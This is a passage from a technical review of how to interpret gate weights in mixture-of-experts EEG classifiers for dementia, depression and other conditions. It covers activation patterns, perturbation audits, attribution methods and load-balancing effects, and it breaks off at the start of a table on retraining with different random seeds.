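For linear models, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues offer a remedy. They convert the classifier's weights $w$ into an activation pattern, which for a single output is

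$$a \propto \Sigma_x w$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the channels over all the data. Each entry of $a$ is proportional to the covariance between one channel and the classifier's output. In the example with weights of 1 and 2, the entry for channel 2 is $-0.30 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 2 = 0$, so the pattern correctly excludes it.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to more complex networks with a method called PatternLocal. The method makes a linear approximation of the model around one input, then uses data near that input to convert the approximation's weights into a pattern. Estimating the pattern requires enough similar recordings, which a dataset of 88 people may not provide. Unlike a gate weight, a pattern shows which inputs vary with the model's score, and it may leave out inputs that the model needs.

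### Designs that separate the inputs

Giving experts absolute power is the easiest way to stop a change in delta from altering alpha's input. However, relative power corrects for some differences between people. A thick skull, for example, weakens all the bands, and dividing by total power removes much of this effect. Without the division, the alpha expert receives alpha power multiplied by a factor specific to each person, and the model may need other bands to cancel that factor. Those bands then act as suppressors, which can make the gate weights harder to interpret as evidence about the disease.

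Another option is to estimate the broadband background, subtract it and give it its own expert. The alpha expert would then receive only the power above the background. This adds a fitting step, which can go wrong in short or noisy recordings, and harmonics would still reach the beta expert.

The most direct way to give each expert its own region is to estimate the activity of the brain's sources and assign experts to those instead of to electrodes. In *Separating Diagnosis from Disease Representation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared source estimates with scalp data for classifying depression, first-episode psychosis and Parkinson's disease. With the same type of classifier, source estimates gave AUCs 0.08 to 0.17 lower than scalp data. A more flexible network reduced the gap to 0.02 or less for depression and psychosis, but it remained 0.16 for Parkinson's disease.

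Source estimates are also less anatomically precise than they look. Shama and colleagues estimated more than 5,000 sources from as few as 19 electrodes, and this problem has infinitely many solutions unless the software adds assumptions. Each estimate combines signals from many electrodes, so the estimates for neighbouring regions still share information. Wang, Shi and colleagues excluded deep structures such as the basal ganglia, which are central to Parkinson's disease, because routine scalp EEG cannot resolve them.

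DMD-EEG keeps two experts separate, one diagnosing from the scalp spectrum and the other from the estimated sources. The experts share no learned features, training passes no corrections between them, and the final probability is always the plain average of their two outputs. This design prevents mixing between the experts and avoids the problems of an adaptive gate, but the model can't favour the better expert for a particular patient.

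Accuracy did not clearly drop. The average reached an AUC of 0.700 for depression, where the best single expert had 0.622, and 0.789 for psychosis, where the best had 0.794. But the depression dataset contains only 53 people, so each test included about 11 of them. The design also keeps the experts separate from each other, but the source expert still combines information across regions. It represents disease as a set of changes in 46 regions and computes the size of each change from the activity of all of them. Wang, Shi and colleagues sensibly base their brain maps on an earlier stage, where each value still belongs to one region and band.

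Separate encoders for each region or band apply the same principle within the model. Each encoder processes only its own input, and the gate is the first component to combine their outputs. No expert can use relationships between its region and another, such as a delay between frontal and occipital rhythms, so the model may miss a disease that mainly disrupts communication between regions.

The remaining option is to keep a powerful backbone and put the gate in front of it. A weight of zero on O1 then removes that channel from everything the network computes. Intermediate weights are less useful. Halving a channel's voltage divides its power by four in every band, so its relative band powers don't change and a model like VMoGE would produce the same prediction. Layers that normalise their inputs can also undo much of the gate's effect.

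An early gate therefore has to switch channels fully on or off, which makes it harder to train because small adjustments have no gradual effect. The gate can also give the backbone inputs unlike its training data. CBraMod offers a partial solution. Its pretraining replaced hidden patches with a special marker, which a gate could insert instead of a flat line. But hiding O1 still leaves O2 and P3, which pick up much of the same occipital activity.

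## Testing gate weights by intervention

Researchers can see from a model's architecture how an interpretation of its gate weights could be wrong, but they have to experiment on the trained model to find out whether it is. They change one thing, such as a recording channel, an expert or the gate weights, and run the model again. If the weights correctly measure how much the model relies on each part, changing a highly weighted part should affect the prediction more than changing the others.

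### A classifier that sees only gated features

In *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence*, Wang and colleagues apply several tests of this kind to a model they call tPoE-EIB. Its name stands for a tempered product of experts with an evidence-information bottleneck. It begins with a pretrained backbone, usually CodeBrain, whose parameters stay frozen. The backbone turns a recording into a grid of features, with one feature vector for each channel in each time segment. Averaging the grid over channels gives one vector per segment, and averaging it over time gives one per channel. Two small networks then compute a sigmoid gate for every segment and every channel. If the $S$ segments have vectors $h_1, \dots, h_S$ and gate values $g_1, \dots, g_S$, the time summary is

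$$\frac{g_1 h_1 + g_2 h_2 + \dots + g_S h_S}{S}$$

The channel summary has the same form, with channels in place of segments.

One expert receives the time summary and the other the channel summary. Neither has its own frequency band or region. The weights a clinician would want to read are the gate values inside the summaries, which seem to show which moments and channels mattered.

If every gate value is 1, both summaries equal the plain average of the whole grid, so the two experts receive different inputs only because of their gates. Because the formula doesn't divide by the sum of the gate values, raising or lowering all of a gate's values together changes the size of its summary. This change could carry information about the diagnosis without favouring any particular channel.

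Each expert outputs a normal distribution for each of 64 hidden numbers, with a mean $\mu$ as its estimate and a variance $\sigma^2$ as its uncertainty. The model multiplies the two experts' distributions together with a third, called the prior, which is centred on zero and has a variance of 1. For each hidden number, the result is a normal distribution with

$$\tau = 1 + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2} + \frac{\alpha_c}{\sigma_c^2}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mu_t + \frac{\alpha_c}{\sigma_c^2}\,\mu_c\right)$$

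where $\tau$ is the precision, or one divided by the variance, and $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_c$ are learned factors between 0 and 1. The classifier sees only the 64 fused means. During training it sees random draws from the fused distributions, and a penalty keeps these close to the prior, which limits how much information can get through.

Suppose the time expert estimates 2 with a variance of 0.5, the channel expert estimates −1 with a variance of 2, and both factors are 0.5. The precision is then 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, and the fused mean is (2 − 0.25)/2.25, or about 0.78. The time expert counts four times as much as the channel expert because it is four times as precise.

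In VMoGE, the gate weights each expert's score in a sum, whereas in tPoE-EIB the gates act on the experts' inputs. Each tPoE-EIB expert's influence on the result depends on its own variance, and a smaller variance increases that influence whatever the expert's gate values are.

The factors $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_c$ are meant to keep the product from counting shared evidence twice, since both summaries come from the same features. Wang and colleagues show that for two equally noisy experts whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the correct factor is $1/(1+\rho)$, which is 1 when the errors are independent and approaches 0.5 as they become identical. The learned factors ended up near 0.5, which is also where they started.

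The restriction did not reduce accuracy compared with the simplest alternative, a linear classifier with unrestricted access to the same backbone. On TUAB, a public dataset of normal and abnormal recordings, tPoE-EIB reached a balanced accuracy of 80.7% and the linear classifier reached 79.0%.

### Whether the gates rank inputs correctly

The first audit measures the insertion-deletion gap. Wang and colleagues rank a recording's channels by gate value. For the insertion curve, they start with an input of zeros and restore the channels from the highest rank down. For the deletion curve, they start with the full recording and set channels to zero in the same order. They rerun the whole model in 10% steps, record the probability of the target class, and subtract the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. They do the same for time segments.

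For example, suppose the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 as each quarter of the channels is restored, and from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 as each quarter is removed. The areas under the two curves are about 0.74 and 0.56, so the gap is about 0.18.

Random rankings have an average gap of zero, because reversing a ranking swaps the two curves and changes the sign of the gap. The curves swap because inserting the top 30% of channels, for example, leaves the model with exactly the same input as deleting the bottom 70%. If the gap is negative, reversing the gate ranking would order the channels better.

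Wang and colleagues tested the model on three public datasets from Temple University Hospital and three private clinical cohorts. The gaps below use the gates' own rankings.

| Task | Balanced accuracy (chance) | Time gap | Channel gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal recording (TUAB) | 80.7% (50%) | 0.161 | 0.061 |
| Six types of EEG event (TUEV) | 48.8% (16.7%) | 0.150 | −0.003 |
| Seizure or no seizure (TUSZ) | 76.4% (50%) | 0.098 | −0.010 |
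| Four stages from healthy to Alzheimer's | 38.5% (25%) | 0.340 | −0.172 |
| Depression | 58.8% (50%) | 0.148 | 0.104 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 58.0% (50%) | 0.196 | −0.040 |

The time gates passed on all six tasks. The channel gates clearly passed on two, did no better than a random order on TUEV and TUSZ, and did much worse than random on Alzheimer's staging. A clinician who used the staging model's highest channel gates to locate its evidence would, on average, look at the wrong electrodes.

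In their main discussion, Wang and colleagues give the TUAB gaps as 0.169 for time and 0.066 for channels. These figures match a separate comparison that ranked inputs by integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual recording. Using integrated gradients instead of gate weights hardly changes the TUAB gaps, but it raises the channel gap from 0.104 to 0.365 for depression and from −0.172 to −0.072 for Alzheimer's staging.

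An explanation method applied after training thus seems to have ranked some inputs better than the gates did, although the gates were part of the prediction. This comparison is tentative because the two sets of figures may come from different training runs. The figures are also identical for TUSZ, which would be surprising if the rankings differed.

Forcing every prediction through a gate therefore does not guarantee that the gate ranks the inputs correctly. One reason is that tPoE-EIB's gates weight features after the CodeBrain backbone has mixed the channels, whereas the audit removes channels from the recording. A further test could delete the features at O1's position instead of the O1 signal. If the gates ranked features well but channels badly, the backbone's mixing would be the likely cause.

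The backbone affects the result. When Wang and colleagues put the same type of gates and experts on CBraMod, the channel gap on TUAB was −0.119 with channels ranked by integrated gradients.

Gate values can also misrank features because, like attention weights, they don't reflect the length of the vectors they multiply. Much of the expert's input may also have little or no effect on its output.

### Dropping an expert

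In a second audit, Wang and colleagues remove an expert by setting its factor $\alpha$ to zero, while keeping the recording and the other expert the same. They also calculate each expert's share of the fused precision, averaged over the 64 hidden numbers. The prior contributes the rest.

| Task | Loss without time expert | Loss without channel expert | Time share | Channel share | Prior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
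| TUAB | 22.6 points | 30.1 points | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| TUEV | 14.5 | 22.4 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| TUSZ | 13.0 | 26.9 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Alzheimer's staging | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Depression | 16.9 | 15.3 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Without the channel expert, balanced accuracy on TUAB falls to about 50.6%, almost exactly chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the channel expert is dominant on that dataset. The trained model clearly needs it, but the losses from removing each expert can't be shares of the model's accuracy above chance, because they add up to 52.7 points and the full model was only 30.7 points above chance.

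A better explanation is that the classifier learned to interpret the two experts together. In the numerical example above, dropping the channel expert moves the fused mean from 0.78 to 1.0, and dropping the time expert moves it to −0.2. A classifier trained on fused estimates may never have seen values like these, so a drop in performance can reflect unfamiliar input as well as missing information. The time expert's summary may still contain useful information despite its near-chance result on its own, and a new classifier trained on that summary alone might do well.

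Small losses are also hard to interpret. Removing either expert lowered the Alzheimer's staging score by less than three points, but the full model was only 13.5 points above chance. The experts may also have duplicated each other. The channel gates were close to 1 across the scalp on this task, so the channel expert received roughly the plain average of all the features.

The precision shares do not predict these losses well. The channel expert's share is 0.55 for Alzheimer's staging, where removing it lowers accuracy by 2.6 points, and 0.24 for TUAB, where removing it lowers accuracy by 30.1 points. Even as a fraction of the accuracy above chance, the loss is about a fifth for Alzheimer's staging and nearly all of it for TUAB. A precision share is another weight inside the model, so it needs the same testing as a gate weight. Wang and colleagues treat it as a description of how the model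 combines its experts and do not offer it as a substitute for perturbation tests.

They also measured how much the two experts' distributions differed. On TUAB, the difference was greater for recordings that the model classified correctly than for those it misclassified.

### Replacing the gate with a constant

A ranking by gate value is of little use when the values are almost equal. In the cerebrovascular model, the time gate had an average value of 0.998 and a standard deviation of about 0.00008. Such a gate might be irrelevant, or the model's accuracy might depend on it staying open. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced all the time-gate values with a single constant and measured accuracy at eight settings between 0 and 0.999.

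For cerebrovascular disease, lowering the constant from 0.999 to 0 reduced accuracy by 7.3 points, with no sudden drop. For depression, accuracy fell by 44.1 points between 0.6 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues infer that the time gate has only a weak effect in the cerebrovascular disease model, while the depression model needs the gate to be nearly open.

The first inference is doubtful. The cerebrovascular model's balanced accuracy averaged 58.0%, only 8.0 points above chance. If the sweep started near that average, closing the time gate removed about nine tenths of that margin.

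The depression result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. A drop of 44.1 points from the reported accuracy of 58.8% would leave 14.7%, far below what a model would get by giving every recording the same label. The sweep may have used a training run with much higher accuracy, but Wang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the existence of a threshold is more credible than its size.

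Setting every gate value to $v$ makes the time summary $v$ times the plain average, so the sweep measures how the model responds to the size of the summary, not whether the gate chose the right moments. To test the choice of moments, a researcher could shuffle the gate values among the segments of a recording, which keeps their average and changes only their order. If accuracy didn't fall much after shuffling, the gate's choice of moments would matter little.

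Similar tests would suit a mixture-of-experts model with one expert per frequency band. Researchers could replace each patient's weights with the dataset average, or swap weights between patients. If the predictions stayed the same, differences between patients' weights could not explain why the model diagnosed one person and not another. Neither test requires altering the EEG signals or retraining the model.

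### VMoGE's weights and its single-band models

Ding and colleagues do not report such tests for VMoGE. They added white noise to the recordings, but this affects all the bands at once. The closest they came to testing the band weights was retraining models with a single expert each. The table compares the AUCs of these models with the bands that the full model's gate favoured. For the three comparisons of dementia severity, the favoured bands come from the regional weights, and it is unclear how these were calculated.

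| Comparison | Bands with the highest weights | Delta alone | Theta alone | Alpha alone | Beta alone | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy vs Alzheimer's | Delta, theta | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Healthy vs frontotemporal dementia | Alpha | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Frontotemporal dementia vs Alzheimer's | Delta, beta, alpha | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
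| CDR 0 vs 1 | Beta | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| CDR 0 vs 2 | Delta, theta | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| CDR 1 vs 2 | Beta | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The band that worked best alone was among those the gate weighted most heavily in only one of the six comparisons, healthy people versus Alzheimer's patients. There, the two bands with the highest weights were also the two that worked best alone. For healthy people versus those with frontotemporal dementia, alpha had the highest weights, but delta worked best alone. For CDR 1 versus 2, beta had the highest weights, but the beta-only model was barely better than chance. For the comparison between the two dementias, theta had the lowest weights but was the best single band.

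Some of these differences are too small to interpret, because the AUCs varied widely between the five test groups, with standard deviations from 0.06 to 0.20. For frontotemporal dementia, delta's AUC is 0.04 higher than alpha's, and each test group in that comparison contained only about ten people. For CDR 1 versus 2, delta and beta differ by 0.13, but their standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.12.

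Even precise AUCs for single-band models would not show how the full mixture uses each band. A single-band model learns new parameters, so its accuracy shows how much diagnostic information this type of network can extract from that band. The full mixture may ignore a useful band because another supplies the same information. It may also make good use of a band that is nearly useless alone, for example to cancel noise in a different band. The gate weights could therefore correctly reflect the mixture's reliance on beta for CDR 1 versus 2, and they could be misleading for Alzheimer's disease even though they agree with the single-band results there.

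The results for CDR 0 versus 2 show how much the two questions can differ. All four single-band models did better than the full mixture, so the mixture was not using all the information in the bands.

To find out what the mixture uses, researchers would have to intervene on the trained mixture. VMoGE's structure allows an unusually informative test because each band affects the prediction through both its own expert and the gate. Researchers could replace a patient's alpha features with another person's in the expert's input alone, then in the gate's input alone, then in both. In the earlier example with constant experts and a gate that depends only on alpha, replacing the features in the expert's input would change nothing, while replacing them in the gate's input could reverse the diagnosis. A high weight on the alpha expert would fairly describe reliance on alpha only if the replacement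 in the expert's input had a large effect.

### Removing a band from the recording

Researchers can also remove a band before the model receives the signal. They apply a band-stop filter to the test recordings to remove, for example, 8–13 Hz, and the trained network classifies them again. This is simplest for networks that take the waveform directly, such as the depression classifier in *MS-MDDNet* (AlAqel, Hussain and Al-Ahmadi, 2026). The classifier processes two-second pieces of 32-channel EEG and labels a longer recording by majority vote over its pieces.

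AlAqel and colleagues base their explanations of how different rhythms influence the network's decisions on a correlation between gamma energy and the network's learned features. This is weaker evidence than an intervention, because a learned feature may follow gamma while responding to beta or muscle activity, both of which can rise and fall with gamma. If filtering gamma out of the test recordings left the predictions unchanged, the correlation would not explain them.

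Another option is to remove a band from all the data and retrain the model. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Graph Learning for Cross-Subject, Cross-Population EEG Emotion Decoding*, for a model that distinguishes positive from negative emotions. Using 62-channel data from 15 people, divided into seven bands, they retrained the model with one band left out, with only one or two bands, and with several. They describe the model's spectral preference as centred on alpha.

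A hypothetical case shows why these procedures can disagree. Suppose delta and theta power carry exactly the same information about a disease, no other band carries any, and a trained mixture uses only theta. Single-band models would do equally well with delta and with theta. Leaving out either band and retraining would not reduce accuracy, since the new model could use the other. Only filtering the test recordings would show that the original mixture relies on theta, because its accuracy would fall sharply without theta and stay the same without delta.

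Real EEG contains a lot of such duplication. He and colleagues also used learned masks to select channels, then retrained their model on those channels. With an average of six of the 62 channels, the model performed nearly as well as with all of them. Most channels were therefore unnecessary after retraining, but the original model may still have relied on many of them.

Relative band power complicates both procedures. In the earlier recording with band powers of 40, 20, 25 and 15, filtering out delta raises alpha's share from 0.25 to about 0.42. The experiment then measures the combined effect of removing delta and raising every other band's share.

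Leaving out one band's share and retraining the network may remove no information, because the shares sum to 1 and the network can recover the missing share by subtracting the others from 1. A valid test would recalculate the shares from the remaining bands. He and colleagues also use relative power, so the interpretation of their results depends on whether they recalculated the shares. Recalculation cannot work for single-band models, because the only remaining share would always be 1.

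### Attribution methods as a second opinion

Attribution methods score a model's inputs without using its gates, so they can serve as an independent check. Ma and Wang (2026), in *EEG-Xplain*, applied six of them to five pretrained EEG models. To score a band at one channel, they filter that band out of the channel and compute integrated gradients along the path from the filtered signal to the original. If $x$ is the original recording, $x'$ the filtered one and $F$ the model's output for a class, the score for channel $c$ and band $b$ is

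$$A_{c,b} = \sum_{t} (x_{c,t} - x'_{c,t}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{c,t}}\big(x' + u\,(x - x')\big)\,du$$

where $t$ runs over the time points. Integrated gradients have the property that all the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends of the path. Only one channel differs here, so the score equals $F(x) - F(x')$, apart from numerical error. A researcher could obtain the same number by running the model twice. The result is therefore a real intervention on the band, and it would apply equally to a model with gates.

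Ma and Wang checked the channel rankings by masking one channel at a time and calculating the rank correlation between each method's scores and the resulting changes in output. The correlations varied widely. For integrated gradients, the correlation was 0.979 when CBraMod classified abnormal recordings in TUAB, but −0.350 when another model, BIOT, classified normal recordings. These figures appear to come from one person per class, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on average, but they do show that a method can succeed on one model and fail on another.

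The results for occlusion, which scores an input by masking it, are more puzzling. They ranged from 0.991 to −0.412 even though the check also works by masking, possibly because the framework scores short patches of a channel and adds them up, while the check masks the whole channel. A network may cope with losing any single second at O1 but fail when it loses all of O1. Which channel matters most can therefore depend on how much of the channel is masked at a time.

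EEG-PRISM can convert scores for time points into scores for frequencies because the signal is a weighted sum of its frequency components. If $x_j = \sum_i W_{ji} z_i$, where $z_i$ is the size of component $i$, then Shama and colleagues show that the component's score is

$$A_i^{z} = z_i \sum_j W_{ji}\,\frac{A_j^{x}}{x_j}$$

The ratio $A_j^{x}/x_j$ measures how strongly the output responds to the signal at time point $j$, and $W_{ji}$ is how much component $i$ contributes there. The conversion needs no retraining, but any errors in the original attributions carry over.

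In seizure recordings, this method gave the highest scores to delta and theta. Shama and colleagues note that clinical notes mentioned theta abnormalities for 43% of the patients and delta abnormalities for 35%. This agreement makes the explanation plausible but does not establish that it is faithful. Gamma scored very low, but preprocessing had removed everything above 30 Hz. In autism, the method associated delta with correct classification of autistic participants and alpha with correct classification of controls, but the model classified only 66% of people correctly.

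Their simulations are stronger evidence because the researchers knew which frequencies defined each class. Gate weights could be tested the same way, by simulating two groups that differ only in alpha activity, training a mixture with one expert per band, and checking whether the alpha expert receives the highest weight. Success would not guarantee success with patients, in whom several bands change at once, but failure would be a good reason to distrust the weights.

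### The problem of unrealistic inputs

Most of these tests give the model a signal that no brain, healthy or sick, would produce. The insertion-deletion audit sets whole channels or moments to zero. To a clinician, a flat channel suggests a faulty electrode or, if the whole recording is flat, an absence of brain activity, so zero is not a neutral input. A network trained on ordinary EEG may respond to it unpredictably, and a large change in output may therefore reflect the strangeness of the input rather than the importance of the missing signal.

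The objection is even more serious for models that use relative band power, which is each band's share of a channel's total power. If a channel's signal is zero, its total power is zero and the shares are undefined. If one band's share is set to zero and the rest are left unchanged, the shares no longer sum to one, which is impossible in a real recording.

Comparing the ranking with a random order partly answers the objection. Ma and Wang subtract the effect of masking channels in random order from the effect of masking them by score. The insertion-deletion gap has a similar safeguard, since random rankings average zero even when the inputs are unrealistic. These comparisons would cancel the disturbance caused by zeros if it were the same for every channel. But zeroing some channels may disturb the network more than zeroing others, so a ranking could score well by identifying those channels.

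A more direct reply is to replace the signal with something realistic. Ma and Wang replace a masked channel with its mean, and a masked time segment with random noise that has the same mean and variance. Neither replacement is very realistic. Ordinary EEG filtering removes constant offsets, so a channel's mean over time is close to zero, and replacing the channel with its mean is almost the same as setting it to zero.

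Random noise has the wrong spectrum. If its samples are independent, its power is spread evenly over frequencies. With VMoGE's band limits, the relative powers would be about 0.08 for delta, 0.09 for theta, 0.11 for alpha and 0.72 for beta. In a model that measures band power, this noise would resemble a burst of beta or muscle activity.

Better replacements are available, but each asks a slightly different question:

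| Replacement for one channel or band | What the model loses | What remains unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| The same channel from another person | Everything specific to the patient at that channel | Its timing does not match neighbouring channels |
| An estimate from neighbouring electrodes | Only what the neighbours cannot supply | The signal is smoother than a real one |
| Noise with the channel's own spectrum | Wave shapes and timing, but not band power | Brief events such as spikes disappear |
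| The band's power reduced to the broadband background | The rhythm itself | Little, if the estimate of the background is good |

The last replacement seems the most suitable for testing whether a model relies on alpha rhythms. A band-stop filter would also remove the background activity in that band, leaving a gap in the spectrum that real EEG does not have. The first two replacements are both useful for testing a claim about an electrode. If replacing O1's signal with another person's changes the prediction but estimating it from neighbouring electrodes does not, the model uses O1 for information that those electrodes also carry.

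The choice of reference signal matters for attribution methods as well. Shama and colleagues used a zero signal as the reference for integrated gradients and random training recordings for DeepSHAP, another attribution method. In their simulations, DeepSHAP identified the correct band in at least 99.8% of cases, compared with 94–99% for integrated gradients, but it was slightly worse at finding the correct region. The methods also differ in other ways, so the reference may not have caused these differences, but a realistic reference evidently doesn't improve every result.

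Retraining is another way to avoid the problem. In a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", researchers take the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, set them to zero in both the training and test data, and train a new model. The new model has learned from data with these zeros, so any remaining loss of accuracy reflects missing information. If the explanation is good, removing its top-ranked inputs should reduce accuracy more than removing randomly ranked ones.

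Because ROAR retrains the model, it no longer tests the original one. Suppose channels O1 and O2 carry the same information and a model relies entirely on O1. When O1 is removed, the retrained model learns to use O2 and does just as well, so ROAR would wrongly count against an explanation that named O1. Volume conduction makes such duplication common in EEG. ROAR is more informative about whether a channel or band is necessary for classifying a dataset, a question that VMoGE's single-band models also address.

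Designers can instead prepare the original model for the test by randomly hiding bands, channels or whole experts during training. The network then learns to make reasonable predictions without them, so removing them later no longer creates an unfamiliar input. In tPoE-EIB, occasionally setting $\alpha_t$ or $\alpha_c$ to zero during training would let the classifier learn to use each expert's estimate alone. This could change the model's accuracy and how it uses its inputs, but the weights and the tests would concern the same model. For a published model trained without this preparation, researchers still have to choose a replacement signal and check whether another choice gives the same ranking.

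## How training makes gates uniform, saturated or unstable

Gate weights depend on training as well as on the recordings. Two models with the same architecture and data can have different gate weights because one had an extra penalty in its training objective, or because they started from different random values.

### Collapse and load balancing

Training can leave some experts almost unused. If the loss $L$ compares only the blended output $y$ with the right answer, the correction that reaches expert $k$ is

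$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_k} = g_k \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

An expert with a gate weight of 0.85 therefore receives a correction 17 times as large as one with a weight of 0.05. The expert with the larger weight improves faster, so training tends to increase its weight further. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) describes the result, called routing collapse, in which a few experts receive most of the inputs and many others are rarely used. In a model with one expert per band, a small early advantage for delta could grow this way even if alpha would have worked just as well.

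The standard remedy is a load-balancing penalty. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its common form for language models, which multiplies each expert's share of the inputs by its average gate weight and adds up the products. If all $K$ experts process every input, as in VMoGE, the equivalent is

$$K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{g}_k^{\,2}$$

where $\bar{g}_k$ is expert $k$'s average weight over the recordings. Average weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a penalty of 2.08, and four equal weights give 1. A short derivation in *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) confirms that equal use is the only minimum. The penalty therefore pushes the average weights of a four-band model towards 0.25 each, whatever the recordings contain.

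Language-model developers use load balancing both to prevent collapse and to spread work evenly over their hardware. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these aims can conflict, because a model may need to use its experts unevenly. An EEG model that runs all four of its small experts on every recording has no hardware load to balance, so its developers have less reason to use a strong balancing penalty.

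*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) measured how such a penalty changes expert use by fitting 16 experts to simulated data from six groups, where the right answer is known. The effective number of experts is one divided by the sum of the squared average weights. Without a penalty, the models used 6.09 effective experts when the groups were equally common. When some groups were more common than others, the models used 3.82 and the correct value was 3.79.

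A mild penalty raised these numbers to about 7.0 and 5.4 without lowering the share of training runs that fitted the data well. Stronger penalties lowered that share from 100% and 85% to between 25% and 45%. The mild penalty is more worrying for anyone interpreting weights, because they could not tell from the quality of the fit that the weights had changed.

Candocia and colleagues also removed the experts with the smallest weights. Models trained without a balancing penalty needed only about six experts, while those trained with a strong one needed nearly all 16. The penalty had changed how the models worked, so their even weights partly reflected real reliance on many experts and were misleading only as evidence about the data. All 16 experts received the same input and could duplicate one another, which is harder for experts with different frequency bands.

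VMoGE's training objective also includes terms beyond classification. Ding and colleagues optimise an evidence lower bound, which rewards a good fit and penalises experts for departing from a prior distribution. Each band has its own prior. If a band's features fit its prior badly, that band's expert may become less useful to the gate for reasons unrelated to dementia. Retraining the model with a weaker prior would show how large this effect is.

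### Uniform weights in an ADHD study

In *Scalable and Interpretable Quantum Mixture of Experts for High-Dimensional Spatio-Temporal Data*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a gate that barely distinguished between its experts. Their model used functional MRI, not EEG, to recognise attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in a dataset of 4,458 young people. Each of its four experts received signals from one brain circuit: default mode, executive control, salience or sensorimotor. The experts contained small quantum circuits, simulated on conventional computers, but an ordinary softmax gate combined their outputs.

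In Park and colleagues' study, all four gate weights stayed at about 0.250, with a variation of 0.003. None differed significantly between participants with ADHD and controls (all p > 0.27). Park and colleagues attribute this to their load-balancing penalty.

The penalty explains the average of 0.250, but it explains the missing group difference less completely. A gate with two experts could give patients weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and an equal number of controls 0.2 and 0.8. The averages would be balanced even though the groups differ greatly. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) reports that, in practice, balancing penalties also tend to make the weights for individual inputs less decisive. But Park and colleagues' gate also received only each region's average signal over time, which may contain little information about ADHD. Training the same model without the penalty would help separate these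 explanations.

Attributions inside the experts did differ between the groups. Park and colleagues calculated how strongly each expert's output responded to its input regions. After correction for multiple comparisons, the responses differed for two executive control networks, an attention network and the front part of the default mode network. A reader of the gate weights alone might have concluded that the model treated the two groups alike.

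These attributions are also weak evidence about ADHD. They describe the experts' outputs, which the gate and classifier then turn into a diagnosis, and the whole model reached a test AUC of only 0.563. An otherwise identical model with an arbitrary division of the regions did about as well, at 0.558.

Park and colleagues also looked for subtypes among 288 participants with ADHD by grouping them in several ways. The groups based on gate weights matched those based on the experts' outputs barely better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.011 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). A clustering algorithm will sort people into groups even if their weights differ only in the third decimal place, so finding groups is not evidence of subtypes.

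### Constant and saturated gates

Designers can add penalties that are supposed to make gates more selective. Wang and colleagues use two of them in tPoE-EIB, the classifier whose sigmoid gates weight channels and time segments. For a gate over $C$ channels, the sparsity and stability penalties are

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} g_j(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \big(g_j(x) - g_j(x')\big)^2$$

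where $x'$ is a slightly altered copy of recording $x$. The sparsity penalty favours low gate values, and the stability penalty favours gates that ignore small changes. The time gate has penalties of the same form.

Wang and colleagues prove that a constant gate can satisfy both penalties. Because it gives every input the same values, $g_j(x) = g_j(x')$ and the stability penalty is exactly zero. The sparsity penalty is small if those values are small. A gate that always selected the same three electrodes would score well on both penalties, and its map would look clean and reproducible.

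The gate could even give every channel a value of 0.01, and the expert's first layer could undo this by multiplying by 100. A gate that varies between recordings may still lower the classification loss, but the two penalties do not require it.

In the four-way Alzheimer's staging task, the gate was instead almost fully open. Its average values in all five scalp regions were within about 0.05 of the maximum of 1.0 for patients with Alzheimer's disease, people with milder complaints and healthy controls. The sparsity penalty should discourage this, but Wang and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001. Closing one of the 58 channels completely would have reduced the training loss by less than 0.00001, whereas guessing evenly among four classes gives a classification loss of about 1.39. A saturated sigmoid gate is also slow to change, as in EEGHyena2.

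Standard statistics can make a saturated gate look informative. Before the analysis, Wang and colleagues predicted higher gate values at the back of the head than at the front for Alzheimer's staging. The difference was in the opposite direction in all three training runs, with an average effect size of −6.54, which is very large by the usual standards. Effect size is a difference divided by its spread, and the spread is tiny when almost every value is close to 1. A difference too small to affect the prediction noticeably can therefore produce a very large effect size.

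### Retraining with another seed

Wang and colleagues suspected that the four-way task was too fine-grained for the gate, so they retrained the model to distinguish only Alzheimer's patients from healthy controls. They repeated the training with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and other random choices. They kept the backbone frozen and trained only the gates, experts and final classifier.

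To find the most informative channels, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to recognise Alzheimer's disease from the 58 channel gate values alone. The table gives the five channels with the largest regression weights for each seed, and the average time-gate values.

| Seed | Top five channels | Time gate, Alzheimer's | Time gate, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
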